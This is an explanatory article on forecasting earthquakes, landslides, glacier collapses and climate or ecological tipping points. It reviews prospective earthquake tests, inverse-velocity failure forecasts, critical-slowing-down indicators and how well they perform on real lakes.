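Forecasts that assumed earthquakes recur at regular intervals also did badly. In 1985 two seismologists predicted an earthquake of about magnitude 6 at Parkfield, California, where several had occurred roughly 22 years apart. They expected it by 1993, but it came in 2004.

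Geller and colleagues' conclusion that earthquakes cannot be predicted drew several replies in *Science*. Wyss, in *Cannot Earthquakes Be Predicted?*, argued that at least some earthquakes are predictable, and compared Geller and colleagues to the experts who told Columbus that nobody could reach India by sailing west. Jackson and Kagan (1997), in *Response*, answered a letter arguing that seismologists should continue to study the processes that lead to ruptures and to test prediction claims statistically.

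The sandpile is also weaker support for the argument than it appears. Once a grain has landed, the rules involve no chance, so someone who could see every square could calculate the resulting avalanche exactly. Even a rough map of how full the squares are would help, because an avalanche cannot travel far through nearly empty ones. Self-organized criticality alone therefore does not make large events unpredictable. The argument also depends on nobody being able to measure enough of the crust's present state, and better instruments could change that.

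Geller and colleagues answered that it makes no practical difference whether prediction is impossible or just extremely hard. Researchers had tried the obvious ideas for a century, and each failure should lower the expected chance that the next attempt will succeed. This is a good reason to doubt another report that radon in a well signalled a coming earthquake, but a weaker reason to doubt predictions based on measurements that nobody could make in 1997.

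### A two-hour signal before large earthquakes

GPS stations can now record the movement of the ground every few minutes. If a fault starts to slide quietly before it breaks, as the preslip model predicts, nearby stations should shift slightly. The shift at a single station would be too small to distinguish from random error, so in a 2023 study in *Science*, Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet added many records together.

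*Do earthquakes start with precursory slow aseismic slip?* (Bletery and Nocquet, 2024) summarizes an analysis of 3,026 GPS records covering the 48 hours before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. For each station, Bletery and Nocquet calculated the direction in which slip at the earthquake's starting point would push the ground, and measured how far the station had moved that way. The sum of all the records rose exponentially over about the last two hours before the earthquakes.

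Adding records together works because independent errors partly cancel. With n records, the signal stands out √n times as clearly, or about 55 times for 3,026. But neighbouring stations share some errors, for example from the positions of the satellites. If every station in a network had the same error, extra stations would not help, and the gain would come only from the number of earthquakes. With 90 earthquakes, it would be √90, or about 9.5 times.

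Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard tested this explanation. They estimated the error common to the stations in each network, subtracted it and repeated the sum. Temblor's *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?* reports that the two-hour slip disappeared.

In *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?*, Bletery and Nocquet confirmed that the correction removes the signal. They replied that the correction may remove real slip too, which is a fair objection, since slip on a fault also moves neighbouring stations together. But another group found a problem that does not depend on the correction. GPS analysts often process the data one day at a time, which can create small jumps at midnight. When the group processed several days continuously, the acceleration also vanished.

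The signal now looks more like an error in the data than like slip, although the tests do not rule out a weaker precursor. Even if the signal is real, it cannot yet be used to issue a warning, because it appears only when researchers add together records from many earthquakes, aligned by the time of rupture, which nobody knows in advance.

### Why forecasts made in advance count for more

Researchers who search old data for earthquake precursors can try many distances, time windows and kinds of signal, and each additional attempt makes a chance match more likely. If they try 100 patterns unrelated to earthquakes, and each has a 5% chance of passing a statistical test, about five will pass. Bradley told Temblor that it isn't surprising to find apparent precursors when looking back, and that the hard part is telling when such behaviour really means a large earthquake is coming.

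In a 2026 study in *Nature Communications*, researchers used machine learning to group small earthquakes into families. According to TechNews' *預測地震有曙光？* (2026), they found unusual clustering and stress release weeks to months before some large earthquakes, but not before others. The finding could help seismologists understand how some faults fail. To use it for forecasting, they would also need to know how often the same patterns appear when no large earthquake follows.

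A prospective test removes most of this freedom, because researchers must submit their forecasts before the earthquakes happen. *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) describes the first large test, the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) experiment in California. Researchers used only data from before 2006 to forecast the expected number of earthquakes of each magnitude in each small cell of the state from 2006 to 2011. An international project, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), then extended these tests to other regions and to daily forecasts.

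Models that fit the past well often lose their advantage in these tests. *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California* (Bayona, Savran and colleagues, 2022) tested models that combined the best RELM forecast with other information. The combined models had looked better than the RELM forecast alone on earlier earthquakes, but they were not significantly better on 40 new ones from 2011 to 2020.

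A longer CSEP experiment collected daily forecasts for California from 27 models between August 2007 and August 2018. Bayona's *A Decade of Prospective Evaluations of One-Day Seismicity Forecasts for California* reports that most models forecast too many earthquakes, especially in quiet periods, but forecast their locations well. The test covered nearly 600 earthquakes, almost all of them moderate. The supplement to *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California*, by Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, lists two test periods that together span most of 2013 to 2018 and contain only 13 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more. Seismologists can therefore say which models forecast moderate aftershocks well, but they would need many more decades of California earthquakes to test forecasts of destructive ones directly.

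### Machine learning against ETAS

Neural networks have so far mostly matched ETAS or done slightly worse. They might find patterns that ETAS misses, because ETAS has only about ten adjustable numbers and modern instruments record so many small earthquakes.

Stockman and colleagues compared five neural models with ETAS on Californian earthquakes, and none beat it overall. Some did well in quiet periods, where ETAS assumes a constant background rate. All did worst during large sequences, when people most need a forecast. None of the five used the magnitudes of past earthquakes as ETAS does, and some used as few as the last 20 events, so a major earthquake soon dropped out of their input.

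Two of the networks could simulate whole days of earthquakes, so Stockman and colleagues also ran CSEP's standard daily tests on them. In the data for all of California, the observed number of earthquakes was consistent with the ETAS forecast on 96% of days and with each network's forecast on about 86%. But after the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake of 2010, all three models at first forecast too few aftershocks.

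Earlier comparisons had made neural networks look better. A widely used set of Japanese data left out November 2010 to December 2011, including the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake, because its creators considered the earthquake sequences too long and treated them as outliers. Its test periods also came just before its training periods, so a network could partly infer an earthquake from the aftershocks in its training data.

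A 2025 study by Foteini Dervisi and colleagues found a clearer practical benefit. They trained models on earthquakes in California, New Zealand, Italy, Japan and Greece to forecast the number of aftershocks in the 24 hours after an earthquake of magnitude 4 or more. The University of Edinburgh's *AI tools forecast aftershock risk in seconds* reports that the models produced forecasts within seconds that were about as good as those from ETAS. Speed matters because, by Omori's law, many aftershocks come in the first hours.

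*EPBench* (2025) reports more mixed results. ETAS had a false alarm rate of 90%, while neural networks gave far fewer false alarms but missed more earthquakes. This is weak evidence of which model is better, because ETAS forecasts a rate and someone must choose the rate at which to sound an alarm. A higher threshold would also give ETAS fewer false alarms and more misses.

Combining the two approaches looks more promising. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, gave a neural network the earthquake rate calculated by ETAS, along with the times and magnitudes of recent earthquakes. They tested it on the 2016–2017 sequence in central Italy, which included a magnitude 6.5 earthquake near Norcia. The network had to forecast earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more, but it could also learn from much smaller ones. In three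 test periods, it forecast the timing of 55–58% of the target earthquakes better than ETAS did. Most of this gain disappeared when the researchers left out earthquakes below about magnitude 2.3.

The network was no better than the Gutenberg–Richter law at forecasting magnitudes. Including small earthquakes helped the network forecast when the next earthquake would come but not how large it would be, as one would expect if large earthquakes begin like small ones. The network used only the times and magnitudes of earlier earthquakes, so the result does not rule out that other measurements, such as slow movement of the ground, could help forecast magnitude.

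### Slopes that speed up before they fall

Forecasters can often use a slope's movement to predict when it will collapse. In 1985 the Japanese researcher Fukuzono set off landslides on a large indoor slope with artificial rain. He found that in the last stage before collapse, the inverse of the slope's speed, 1/v, fell roughly in a straight line towards zero. Extending this line to zero, where the speed would be infinite, gives the forecast time of collapse.

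Suppose a hillside moves at 0.5 m a day on day 0 and 1 m a day on day 5. The inverse speed has fallen from 2 to 1 in five days. If it keeps falling at this rate, it will reach zero on day 10. On day 9 the slope would be moving at 5 m a day.

A small error in measuring speed can shift the forecast by about a day. If the true speed on day 5 was 0.9 m a day, the forecast moves to day 11.3, and if it was 1.1 m a day, the forecast moves to day 9.2. Geologists therefore fit the line to many measurements and update it as new ones arrive.

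The line is straight only if the acceleration is proportional to the square of the speed. Barry Voight, a geologist who studied volcanoes as well as landslides, proposed a more general rule:

dv/dt = A × v^α

The same two speeds give a forecast collapse on day 10 if α = 2, day 8.9 if α = 2.2, and day 17 if α = 1.5. The value of α is often close to 2, especially when a new sliding surface is forming through solid rock, but a forecaster does not know it in advance. If the line bends downwards near the end, collapse comes sooner than a straight-line forecast, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

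Mines provide the largest set of practical tests because many use radar to monitor their walls. Cabrejo-Liévano studied 74 wall failures in mines around the world. *Failures in Open-Pit Mines and Uncertainty when Predicting Collapses*, from GroundProbe, a company that sells such radars, gives errors for one common setup that measures the wall's speed over one hour. In 5% of cases, the wall collapsed at least 8.5 hours before the forecast time. Most unsuccessful forecasts used speeds averaged over 24 hours. Long averages help detect slow acceleration early, but they react too slowly when collapse is near.

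Wei points out in *A reliability evaluation of four landslide failure forecasting methods* that most published tests of the method are hindcasts that use all the measurements up to the collapse. This makes the method look more reliable than it is, because a forecaster watching a moving slope has only part of the curve and does not know whether the slope will collapse. Intrieri, Carlà and Gigli, in *Forecasting the time of failure of landslides at slope-scale*, also review the simpler approach of raising the alarm when the slope's speed passes a fixed threshold. A threshold cannot predict when the slope will collapse, but it does not depend on the shape of the curve.

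The same reasoning works for some volcanoes, because rising magma fractures the rock around it. Forecasters can use the daily number of small earthquakes in place of the speed. In the early 1980s, geologists at Mount St. Helens in the United States used earthquakes, gas emissions and accelerating ground movement to forecast most of the eruptions that built its lava dome.

### The collapse above Blatten

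The Birch glacier hung above the village of Blatten in the Swiss canton of Valais. Science Feedback's *Glacier collapse recently buried Swiss village* reports that scientists had regarded it as a possible hazard for decades because its lower end was thickening while its upper part thinned. On 14 May 2025, a local observer for the Swiss avalanche warning service reported a small rockfall above the village. The rock came from the Kleines Nesthorn, a peak above the glacier, and measurements soon showed that part of the peak was unstable. On 19 May, the authorities evacuated about 300 residents.

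Over the next day or so, about 1.5 million cubic metres of rock fell onto the glacier. More followed, and by 25 May the debris was up to 81 m high. The extra weight sped up the glacier, which was moving up to 4.5 m a day by 24 May and 10 m a day by 27 May. On the afternoon of 28 May the glacier collapsed and buried most of the village. A 64-year-old shepherd outside the evacuation zone died, according to *2025 Blatten glacier collapse*.

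The two speeds allow a rough check of the inverse-velocity method. The inverse speed fell from 0.22 to 0.10 in three days, which points to a collapse on 29 May, about two and a half days after the second measurement. The glacier fell about a day earlier. The speeds are rounded and may come from different parts of the glacier, so they cannot give a precise date. The estimate would have been close enough to keep people away, but too imprecise to justify letting anyone return for one more day.

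The evacuation did not depend on this calculation. Residents left nine days before the collapse because the peak was unstable, and before the glacier had sped up noticeably. There was almost no further warning immediately before the collapse. A landslide blog in Eos (2025) points to stronger ground vibrations in roughly the last two minutes, though its author was unsure what caused them.

Daniel Farinotti, a glaciologist at ETH Zurich, said soon after the Birch Glacier collapsed that the exact causes were far from fully understood (quoted in Science|Business' *What ETH researchers know about the collapse of the Birch Glacier*). The monitoring team could save lives without a full explanation because they could see the rock and ice moving. By contrast, 125 people died in the valley below when the Kolka glacier in the Russian Caucasus collapsed in 2002, according to WSL's *What glacier researchers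 know about the collapse of the Birch Glacier*.

### Acceleration that stops, and failure without it

A slope can speed up and then slow down again, especially if rain caused the acceleration. Water raises the pressure in the cracks and loosens the slope, and friction can slow it once the water drains. At Veslemannen in western Norway, the authorities evacuated the people below an unstable mountainside 16 times between 2014 and 2019. Most of the slope stayed in place the first 15 times, and the residents went home. It fell during the last evacuation, in September 2019, with nobody in its path.

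Volcanic unrest often ends without an eruption. Between 1982 and 1984, the ground at Pozzuoli, on the Campi Flegrei volcano near Naples, rose by about 1.8 m amid thousands of small earthquakes. Around 40,000 people had to leave their homes, but the volcano did not erupt.

In other failures, nobody detects an acceleration in time. In July 2022 part of the Marmolada glacier in the Italian Alps broke off on a warm day and killed 11 climbers. Meltwater had probably built up inside the ice, and nobody was measuring the glacier's movement closely enough to see a change. Mount Ontake in Japan was under constant observation, but it still erupted with little warning in September 2014, killing 63 people near the summit. Underground water flashed to steam and caused the eruption, without the long rise of magma that often gives warning. Small earthquakes had increased about two weeks earlier and then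 declined, so the alert stayed at its lowest level. The ground began to tilt noticeably only about seven minutes before the eruption.

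## Measuring whether a system is losing stability

A geologist can watch a slope speed up before it falls, but a lake, a forest or an ocean current may look almost unchanged until it crosses a tipping point. Researchers therefore look for critical slowing down, which means that a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it loses stability. In *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (2024), Dakos, Boulton and colleagues trace the idea to a 1984 paper by Wissel. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues argued that the same warning signs should appear in ecosystems, the climate and financial markets, because very different systems behave alike near a tipping point.

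### Why recovery slows down

Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*, use one of the simplest models that has a tipping point:

rate of change of x = x − x³/3 − m + noise

Here x is the state of the system, such as the strength of an ocean current, and m is the pressure on it, such as the fresh water flowing into the ocean. The noise stands for weather and other random disturbances. When m is 0, the system has a stable state at x = 1.73. As m rises, this state moves to lower x, and at m = 0.667 it reaches x = 1 and disappears. The system then drops to a distant state at x = −2.

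The slope of x − x³/3 is 1 − x², so a small displacement from the stable state shrinks at a rate of x² − 1, the recovery rate. At m = 0 this rate is 3 − 1 = 2, and a disturbance halves in 0.35 of the model's time units. At m = 0.624 the stable state is at x = 1.2, the recovery rate is 1.44 − 1 = 0.44, and a disturbance halves in 1.6 units. The usual picture is a ball in a bowl that becomes flatter as m rises, so the ball rolls back more slowly.

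Ecologists can sometimes disturb a small system on purpose and time its recovery, but nobody can do this to the Atlantic. However, the weather disturbs the Atlantic constantly, and slower recovery changes the resulting fluctuations in two ways. They become larger, because each disturbance has faded less when the next one arrives. If the noise has strength σ, it adds variance at a rate of σ², while recovery removes it at a rate of 2 × recovery rate × variance. The two balance when

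variance = σ² / (2 × recovery rate)

The fluctuations also last longer, so each reading resembles the previous one more closely. The correlation between readings a time T apart, called the autocorrelation, is exp(−recovery rate × T). The table gives both indicators as m approaches the tipping point at 0.667.

| Pressure m | Stable state x | Recovery rate | Variance compared with m = 0 | Correlation, readings one time unit apart |
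|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 2.00 | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| 0.375 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 0.29 |
| 0.624 | 1.20 | 0.44 | 4.5 | 0.64 |
| 0.656 | 1.10 | 0.21 | 9.5 | 0.81 |

Most of the rise in variance comes near the tipping point. At m = 0.375 the system is more than halfway there, but the variance has risen by only 60%.

Close to the tipping point, the recovery rate falls roughly with the square root of the remaining distance, so the square of the rate falls almost in a straight line. A researcher could extend that line to zero to estimate the tipping point, much as geologists do with the inverse speed of a slope. A line through the second and third rows of the table reaches zero at m = 0.659, close to the true value. With real data, a researcher knows the recovery rate only roughly and may not know how fast m is rising. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity of early warning signals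 for climate tipping points*, write that the standard indicators cannot be used to predict when a system will tip, because they give no absolute distance to the tipping point.

Researchers usually look for a rise in both indicators, because variance also depends on the strength of the noise. If the noise became twice as strong while m stayed at 0, the variance would quadruple, nearly as large an increase as in the third row, but the correlation would stay at 0.14. This check fails if the disturbances start to last longer, for instance because wet and dry spells become more persistent. *Ruelle--Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) treats such changing, correlated noise as the sharpest test of any early-warning theory, because it can look like critical slowing down.

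Scheffer and colleagues also describe two signs that do not come from slower recovery. Near a tipping point, the bowl is flatter on the side facing the other state, so the system spends more time there and its readings become lopsided. If the noise is strong, the system may also "flicker", or jump back and forth between the two states before settling in the new one.

None of these signs is universal. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) describes models in which the bowl becomes narrower and steeper as the system approaches the transition. Recovery then speeds up, and variance and correlation fall, so a researcher who tests only for a rise would miss the warning. The timing of the signs also varies. Scheffer and colleagues report that slowing typically starts far from the tipping point in the models they reviewed. However, *Early Warning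 Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in systems with many variables, the usual indicators may appear only very close to the tipping point.

### From a record to a signal

Suppose an ecologist has 400 weekly readings from a lake and wants to know whether it is losing stability. She has to decide which variable to use, how to remove trends, how many readings to include in each calculation and how to test the result.

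The choice of variable matters because a complex system usually loses stability in only one direction, meaning one particular combination of its variables. If that combination supplies a tenth of the variance in her readings and its own variance becomes 4.5 times as large, the total rises by only 35%, which she could easily mistake for chance. Lohmann and Gottwald (2025), in *Choosing observables that capture critical slowing down before tipping points*, warn that a variable chosen in advance may show no signal, or even the opposite one. The Atlantic circulation may be such a case. Lohmann (2025), in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, uses a simple model in which water sinks in two regions and the sinking stops in one before the other. The model has several tipping points, and they do not follow the standard pattern, so the choice of variable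 affects the signal.

The ecologist then removes the trend and the seasonal cycle, because both can look like slow fluctuations. For example, if uncorrelated random readings with a standard deviation of 1 also rise steadily by 4 over the period she analyses, their variance increases from 1 to 2.3 and the correlation between neighbouring readings from 0 to about 0.57. A trend that starts partway through the record can therefore make both indicators rise even though stability has not changed.

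Analysts usually remove a trend by drawing a smooth curve through the readings and analysing only the departures from it. A curve that is too stiff leaves some of the trend in the data, while one that follows the readings too closely removes the slow fluctuations they are looking for. Subtracting each reading from the next removes a straight trend, but Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes advise against it because it also distorts the correlation.

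The time between readings should roughly match the time the lake takes to recover. In the model above, the correlation rises from 0.14 to 0.64 when readings are one time unit apart. With readings five units apart, it would rise only from almost 0 to 0.11, because most disturbances would fade between readings. With readings a thousandth of a unit apart, it would rise only from 0.998 to 0.9996, a change that a small measurement error could hide.

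The ecologist calculates the indicators in a moving window, often about half the length of the record. The first window covers readings 1 to 200, the next covers 2 to 201, and so on. Short windows give noisy estimates. If the true correlation is 0.3, an estimate from 50 readings has a standard error of about 0.13, so the estimate could plausibly fall between 0.04 and 0.56. A very long window mixes recent readings with old ones from when the lake was more stable, which hides a late change.

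Researchers commonly use Kendall's tau to measure whether an indicator rises. Tau is the number of pairs of windows in which the later value is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. If five windows give correlations of 0.20, 0.30, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.50, the later value is higher in nine of the ten pairs and lower in one, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Tau is 1 for a steady rise and about 0 when there is no overall trend.

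A high tau can occur even if the lake's stability never changes. Neighbouring windows in the lake example share 199 of their 200 readings, so the indicator drifts smoothly up or down, and a test that treats the windows as independent would often find a significant rise by chance. The ecologist therefore needs a null model, which shows what trends to expect when stability is constant. Clarke and colleagues create 1,000 artificial versions of the indicator series that keep its slow and fast swings but shuffle their timing. They can then count a rise as significant only if it is steeper than 95% of the artificial ones.

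Rietkerk and colleagues add that the null model should include anything else that could have changed the data, such as better instruments. They also recommend that researchers limit how many settings they try and choose them on independent grounds, such as the system's known recovery time. Otherwise, searching for a good window or filter produces false positives, just as searching old data produces false earthquake precursors. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) warns that settings chosen because they give accurate signals before past tipping points may fail on future ones.

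### The pressure must change slowly

All these calculations assume that the system stays close to its stable state while the pressure on it rises. That requires the pressure to change slowly compared with the system's response. Clarke and colleagues measure this with the ratio of the system's time scale to that of the pressure. At a ratio of 0.01, their simulated record lasts 60 of the system's time units, so the system can respond to many disturbances. At a ratio of 1, the record lasts only 0.6 units, which is barely enough for one recovery.

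They simulated thousands of records in which m rose from 0 to 0.6, stopping before the tipping point, and thousands in which it stayed at 0. They then checked how well rising variance or correlation separated the two groups. The indicators had skill for ratios up to about 0.1 with the best window length, but a poor choice of window could lower that limit to below 0.01.

Many parts of the climate system respond too slowly to meet this condition. The table gives the researchers' estimates for a pressure that changes over 50 years, which corresponds to about 3°C of global warming by the end of the century.

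| System | Its time scale, in years | Ratio to 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1,000–15,000 | 20–300 |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 500–13,000 | 10–260 |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 15–300 | 0.3–6 |
| Amazon rainforest | 50–200 | 1–4 |

Even the lowest ratio, 0.3 for the Atlantic, is three times the limit that Clarke and colleagues found. For the ice sheets, the ratio is at least 100 times the limit. These estimates are crude, and the limit comes from one simple model. Small disturbances may also fade faster than a whole ice sheet responds, which would lower the relevant ratios. Still, the ratios exceed the limit by enough to cast doubt on any signal based only on a recent record from one of these systems.

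A system that responds slowly can pass its tipping point and still recover if the pressure falls again soon enough. A warning could therefore be useful even if it came slightly late.

If a slowly driven system tips, it may also put sudden pressure on a second system that depends on it. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* finds cases in which the first system gives a usable warning signal and the second gives none.

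### Using maps, many variables and neural networks

When the pressure on a system changes too fast for a long record to help, researchers can compare many places at one moment. If the patches of a forest respond independently, 1,000 patches provide as much information as 1,000 separate histories of one patch. As the forest loses stability, the patches should differ more from one another, and each should stay unusually green or brown for longer. Researchers can calculate the variation between patches, called the spatial variance, from a single satellite image, without a moving window.

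Clarke and colleagues tested this by linking ten copies of their model in a ring. When the copies did not affect one another, the spatial indicators still had some skill at a ratio of about 1, ten times the limit for a single record. The advantage disappeared when neighbouring copies influenced one another so strongly that the whole ring moved together, because the ring then contained only one independent history.

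Spatial indicators should therefore suit forests better than ocean currents. They would barely work for the Amazon if its true ratio is at the lower end of the estimated range. The Atlantic circulation moves more as a whole, so both kinds of indicator may fail if its true ratio is near the upper end of the range. The simulated ring was uniform, while a real forest is wetter in some places than in others. Researchers have to remove such permanent differences from the data first, or they will count them as fluctuations.

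In dry regions, the pattern of the vegetation can be another sign. Models of some deserts predict that plants form regular patterns as the land gets closer to becoming bare, and that these patterns change in a predictable order. However, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes note that gaps, spots and bands can all be stable under the same conditions, so the type of pattern alone does not show how close the land is to becoming bare.

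Methods that use many variables can help with the first step of the procedure. Lohmann and Gottwald search the data for the combination of variables that recovers most slowly, so they don't have to guess which variable will slow down. Their algorithm calculates how similar every pair of recorded states is, then simulates a random walk that mostly steps between similar states. The features of the data that persist longest during the walk are candidates for the slow combination. In simple models and in a detailed model of the global ocean, the method found variables with strong signals. But the data sets typically contained about 10,000 points, far more than most records of real systems.

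Other measures may work in systems that never settle. Animal populations can rise and fall in cycles or vary chaotically even without outside disturbances. *Early warning signals of complex critical transitions in deterministic dynamics* (Evers, Borsboom and colleagues, 2024) simulated four competing species without noise and tested indicators on 16 transitions between steady, cyclic and chaotic behaviour. The indicators worked well for most of the transitions, including some for which theory predicts no critical slowing down. They picked up gradual changes in the size, shape and rhythm of the fluctuations. No single sign preceded every transition, so a user would need to know roughly what kind of transition to expect.

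Machine learning can combine several signs. Researchers simulate many systems, some approaching a tipping point and some stable, and train a classifier to tell their records apart. The classifier can learn how much weight to give variance, correlation and other features, or find patterns that these measures miss. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes report that EWSNet, a neural network trained this way, detected transitions in complex simulations and some real data better than single indicators did.

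A classifier's results depend on its training simulations. If these leave out changing instruments or persistent weather, the classifier may misclassify their effects as a loss of stability. It can also fail on a system unlike any in its training data, as the AI weather model trained without strong cyclones did.

### Tipping by chance

Random disturbances can tip a system that is still stable by pushing the ball over the rim of the bowl. The average wait before this happens grows roughly as exp(2H/σ²), where H is the height of the rim above the bottom and σ is again the strength of the noise. In the model of Clarke and colleagues, H falls from 0.75 at m = 0 to 0.012 at m = 0.624. With σ = 0.1, this shortens the average wait from more than 10⁶⁵ time units to about 160.

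A system under slowly rising pressure will therefore usually tip somewhat early, because of a disturbance it would once have survived. Variance and correlation can still give useful warning, since they rise as the system loses stability. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* calls this a race against the clock, because researchers must collect enough readings before a chance disturbance tips the system.

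If the pressure stays constant, a system can still tip by chance when an unusually large disturbance, or an unlucky run of smaller ones, carries it over the rim. The recovery rate does not change beforehand, so it gives no such warning.

### Tipping because conditions change too fast

A system can also tip because conditions change faster than it can adjust, even if it would be stable under each of those conditions if they held steady. In some models of peat soils, microbes give off heat as they break down the peat. The soil loses this heat and remains stable if the air warms slowly, but if the air warms too fast, the soil heats itself and releases a sudden burst of carbon. In the picture of the ball, this is like pulling the bowl sideways so quickly that the ball rolls over the rim, even though the bowl keeps its shape.

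Researchers disagree about whether variance and correlation give any warning of rate-induced tipping. Rietkerk and colleagues write that early-warning signals cannot anticipate it. Dakos and colleagues say that it could show a signal, and cite *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (Ritchie and Sieber, 2015).

Critical slowing down can occur in a moving system even though each fixed position of the bowl is equally stable. In the model that Ritchie and Sieber studied, the bottom of the bowl never becomes flatter, so the recovery rate there is always 2. But when the bowl moves, the ball lags behind the bottom and sits partway up the side, where the slope changes more gently. If a steady motion holds the ball a quarter of the way from the bottom to the rim, its recovery rate is only 1.

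Ritchie and Sieber moved the bowl about 6% slower than the speed that would tip the ball without noise, and small random disturbances still tipped it in about 36% of cases. When the bowl was moving fastest, the correlation had only just begun to rise and the variance had hardly changed. But the ball most often tipped about 1.5 time units later, and both indicators had risen by then.

This shows that a signal can exist, but it is weak evidence that one would be useful in practice. The warning time was only about three times the system's ordinary recovery time. Ritchie and Sieber also calculated the indicators from the probabilities of all possible runs at each instant. Someone with a single record would have to estimate them in a moving window, which would normally need to cover many recovery times. By the time those estimates clearly rose, the system would probably have tipped. Rietkerk and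 colleagues are therefore closer to right about practical use.

Ritchie has since reached a similar view. Ritchie, Kachhara and Ashwin (2026), in *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping*, write that under rapid change, indicators based on critical slowing down fail or come too late to be early warnings. They also show that faster change is not always more dangerous. In one of their examples, the original stable state disappears for a time and then returns. If the change is slow, the system has time to tip into the other state, but if it is fast, the original state returns before the system can tip. At an intermediate speed, small disturbances determine which runs tip.

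Their alternative uses a model to calculate the boundary between states that will end in tipping and states that will not, given how the pressure will change. The boundary moves as the pressure changes, and the system's distance from it serves as the warning. In a simplified model of the Atlantic circulation, this method compared favourably with simple thresholds on the state of the ocean. It needs no record of past fluctuations, but the user must know the system's present state, its equations and the future pressure. Researchers usually turn to variance and correlation because they lack a good model of the Atlantic, and without one they could not use this method.

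## Testing whether early-warning signals are right

In a simulation, researchers know whether a tipping point is coming, so they can check whether a signal was right. A fair test on real systems needs some that tip and some that don't, and researchers must choose their method before they know which ones tip. Experiments on whole lakes come closest to such a test. Monitoring records cover many more cases but with less control, and the Atlantic circulation is a single case whose outcome nobody knows yet.

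### Tipping a lake on purpose

A small lake is one of the few ecosystems that researchers can push towards a tipping point while watching a similar one nearby. In an experiment reported in 2011, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a lake in Wisconsin until its food web changed. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes write that variance and autocorrelation in the water-quality and plankton data rose as the lake approached the change, as theory predicts. Carpenter's team also monitored a neighbouring lake that they left alone. If a hot summer had caused the larger fluctuations, both lakes should have shown them.

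In later experiments, described in *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes*, Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues (2017) added nutrients to a whole lake in each of six trials to turn clear water into a bloom of cyanobacteria, microbes often called blue-green algae. They tracked the variability and autocorrelation of algal pigments and dissolved oxygen, and counted a warning when these departed far enough from their values in an untreated lake. Blooms followed in five of the six trials, and at least one indicator gave a warning before four of the five. Larger blooms came with more signals. The warnings came between 1 and 61 days ahead, so some would have left time to treat the lake, while others would have left barely enough time to close a beach.

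These experiments are the best evidence that the signals can work outside computer simulations, because the researchers caused the change themselves and had an untreated lake for comparison. They show much less about false alarms, since only one trial ended without a bloom. The researchers also knew they were pushing the lake towards a bloom, whereas a lake manager would not know whether the lake was heading towards one.

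### Lakes that changed on their own

*Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems* (Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues, 2016) tested the signals on monitoring records from five lakes that had undergone sudden, lasting changes. The researchers chose 14 variables, such as the amount of algae or the clarity of the water, that should matter given what ecologists know about each lake. The records of these variables contained 16 abrupt shifts. For the period before each shift, the researchers calculated four indicators: autocorrelation, standard deviation, skewness (how lopsided the readings are) and the strength of slow fluctuations compared with fast ones.

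At least one of the four indicators changed in the expected direction before 14 of the 16 shifts, which is about what chance alone would produce. Autocorrelation and the ratio of slow to fast fluctuations rose before the same ten shifts, so the four indicators count as roughly three. If three indicators moved at random, at least one would move in the expected direction 7 times in 8, or before 14 of 16 shifts. Individually, the four indicators were right in 36 of 64 cases, or 56%. Only three of the 64 trends differed significantly from most of the trends in artificial records whose stability never changed.

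Gsell and colleagues chose some of the best-documented lakes in the world and used variables known to play a role in the change. Even so, all four indicators failed for the cyanobacteria of Lake Washington in the United States. Because every record in the study ended in a shift, it could not show how often the indicators rise when no shift follows.

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) included such records in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*. They examined plankton in nine lakes and first assessed which abrupt changes looked like tipping points, checking, for example, whether a small change in temperature or nutrients had produced a large response and whether the lake had two distinct states under similar conditions. Only four of the 18 plankton communities, one of plants and one of animals in each lake, met these criteria. One of the four was the plant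 plankton of Lake Washington, which includes the cyanobacteria, so the lack of a tipping point is unlikely to explain the earlier failure there.

The researchers then tested the signals on 44 records that led up to a tipping point and 242 that did not. They prepared the data in whichever way gave the most correct predictions for the lakes that tipped, so the results are close to a best case. The most successful method combined several kinds of plankton and added each new reading to a growing record. It was right for 59% of monthly records and 71% of yearly ones, but both estimates were uncertain enough that the true rate could be 50%. The classic method, which uses one variable and a moving window, was right for only 29% of yearly records.

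One version of EWSNet, the neural network that had done well on simulated transitions, gave an alarm for 92% of the monthly records that led to a tipping point, but also for 80% of those that did not. If those rates applied to all 286 records, it would give about 40 correct alarms and 194 false ones. About 17% of its alarms would be right, while 15% of all the records led to a tipping point, so a lake manager would learn almost nothing from an alarm. Another version, trained on rescaled data, missed nearly all the tipping points.

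In a broader 2016 test, Sarah Burthe and colleagues applied early-warning indicators to 126 long-term ecological data sets and found that correct warnings were rare.

### Why most published cases look successful

These results seem to conflict with the rest of the literature. Dakos and colleagues screened 887 publications and found 229 that applied early-warning signals to real data. About 68% reported success, 25% mixed results, 5% inconclusive results and only 3% failure.

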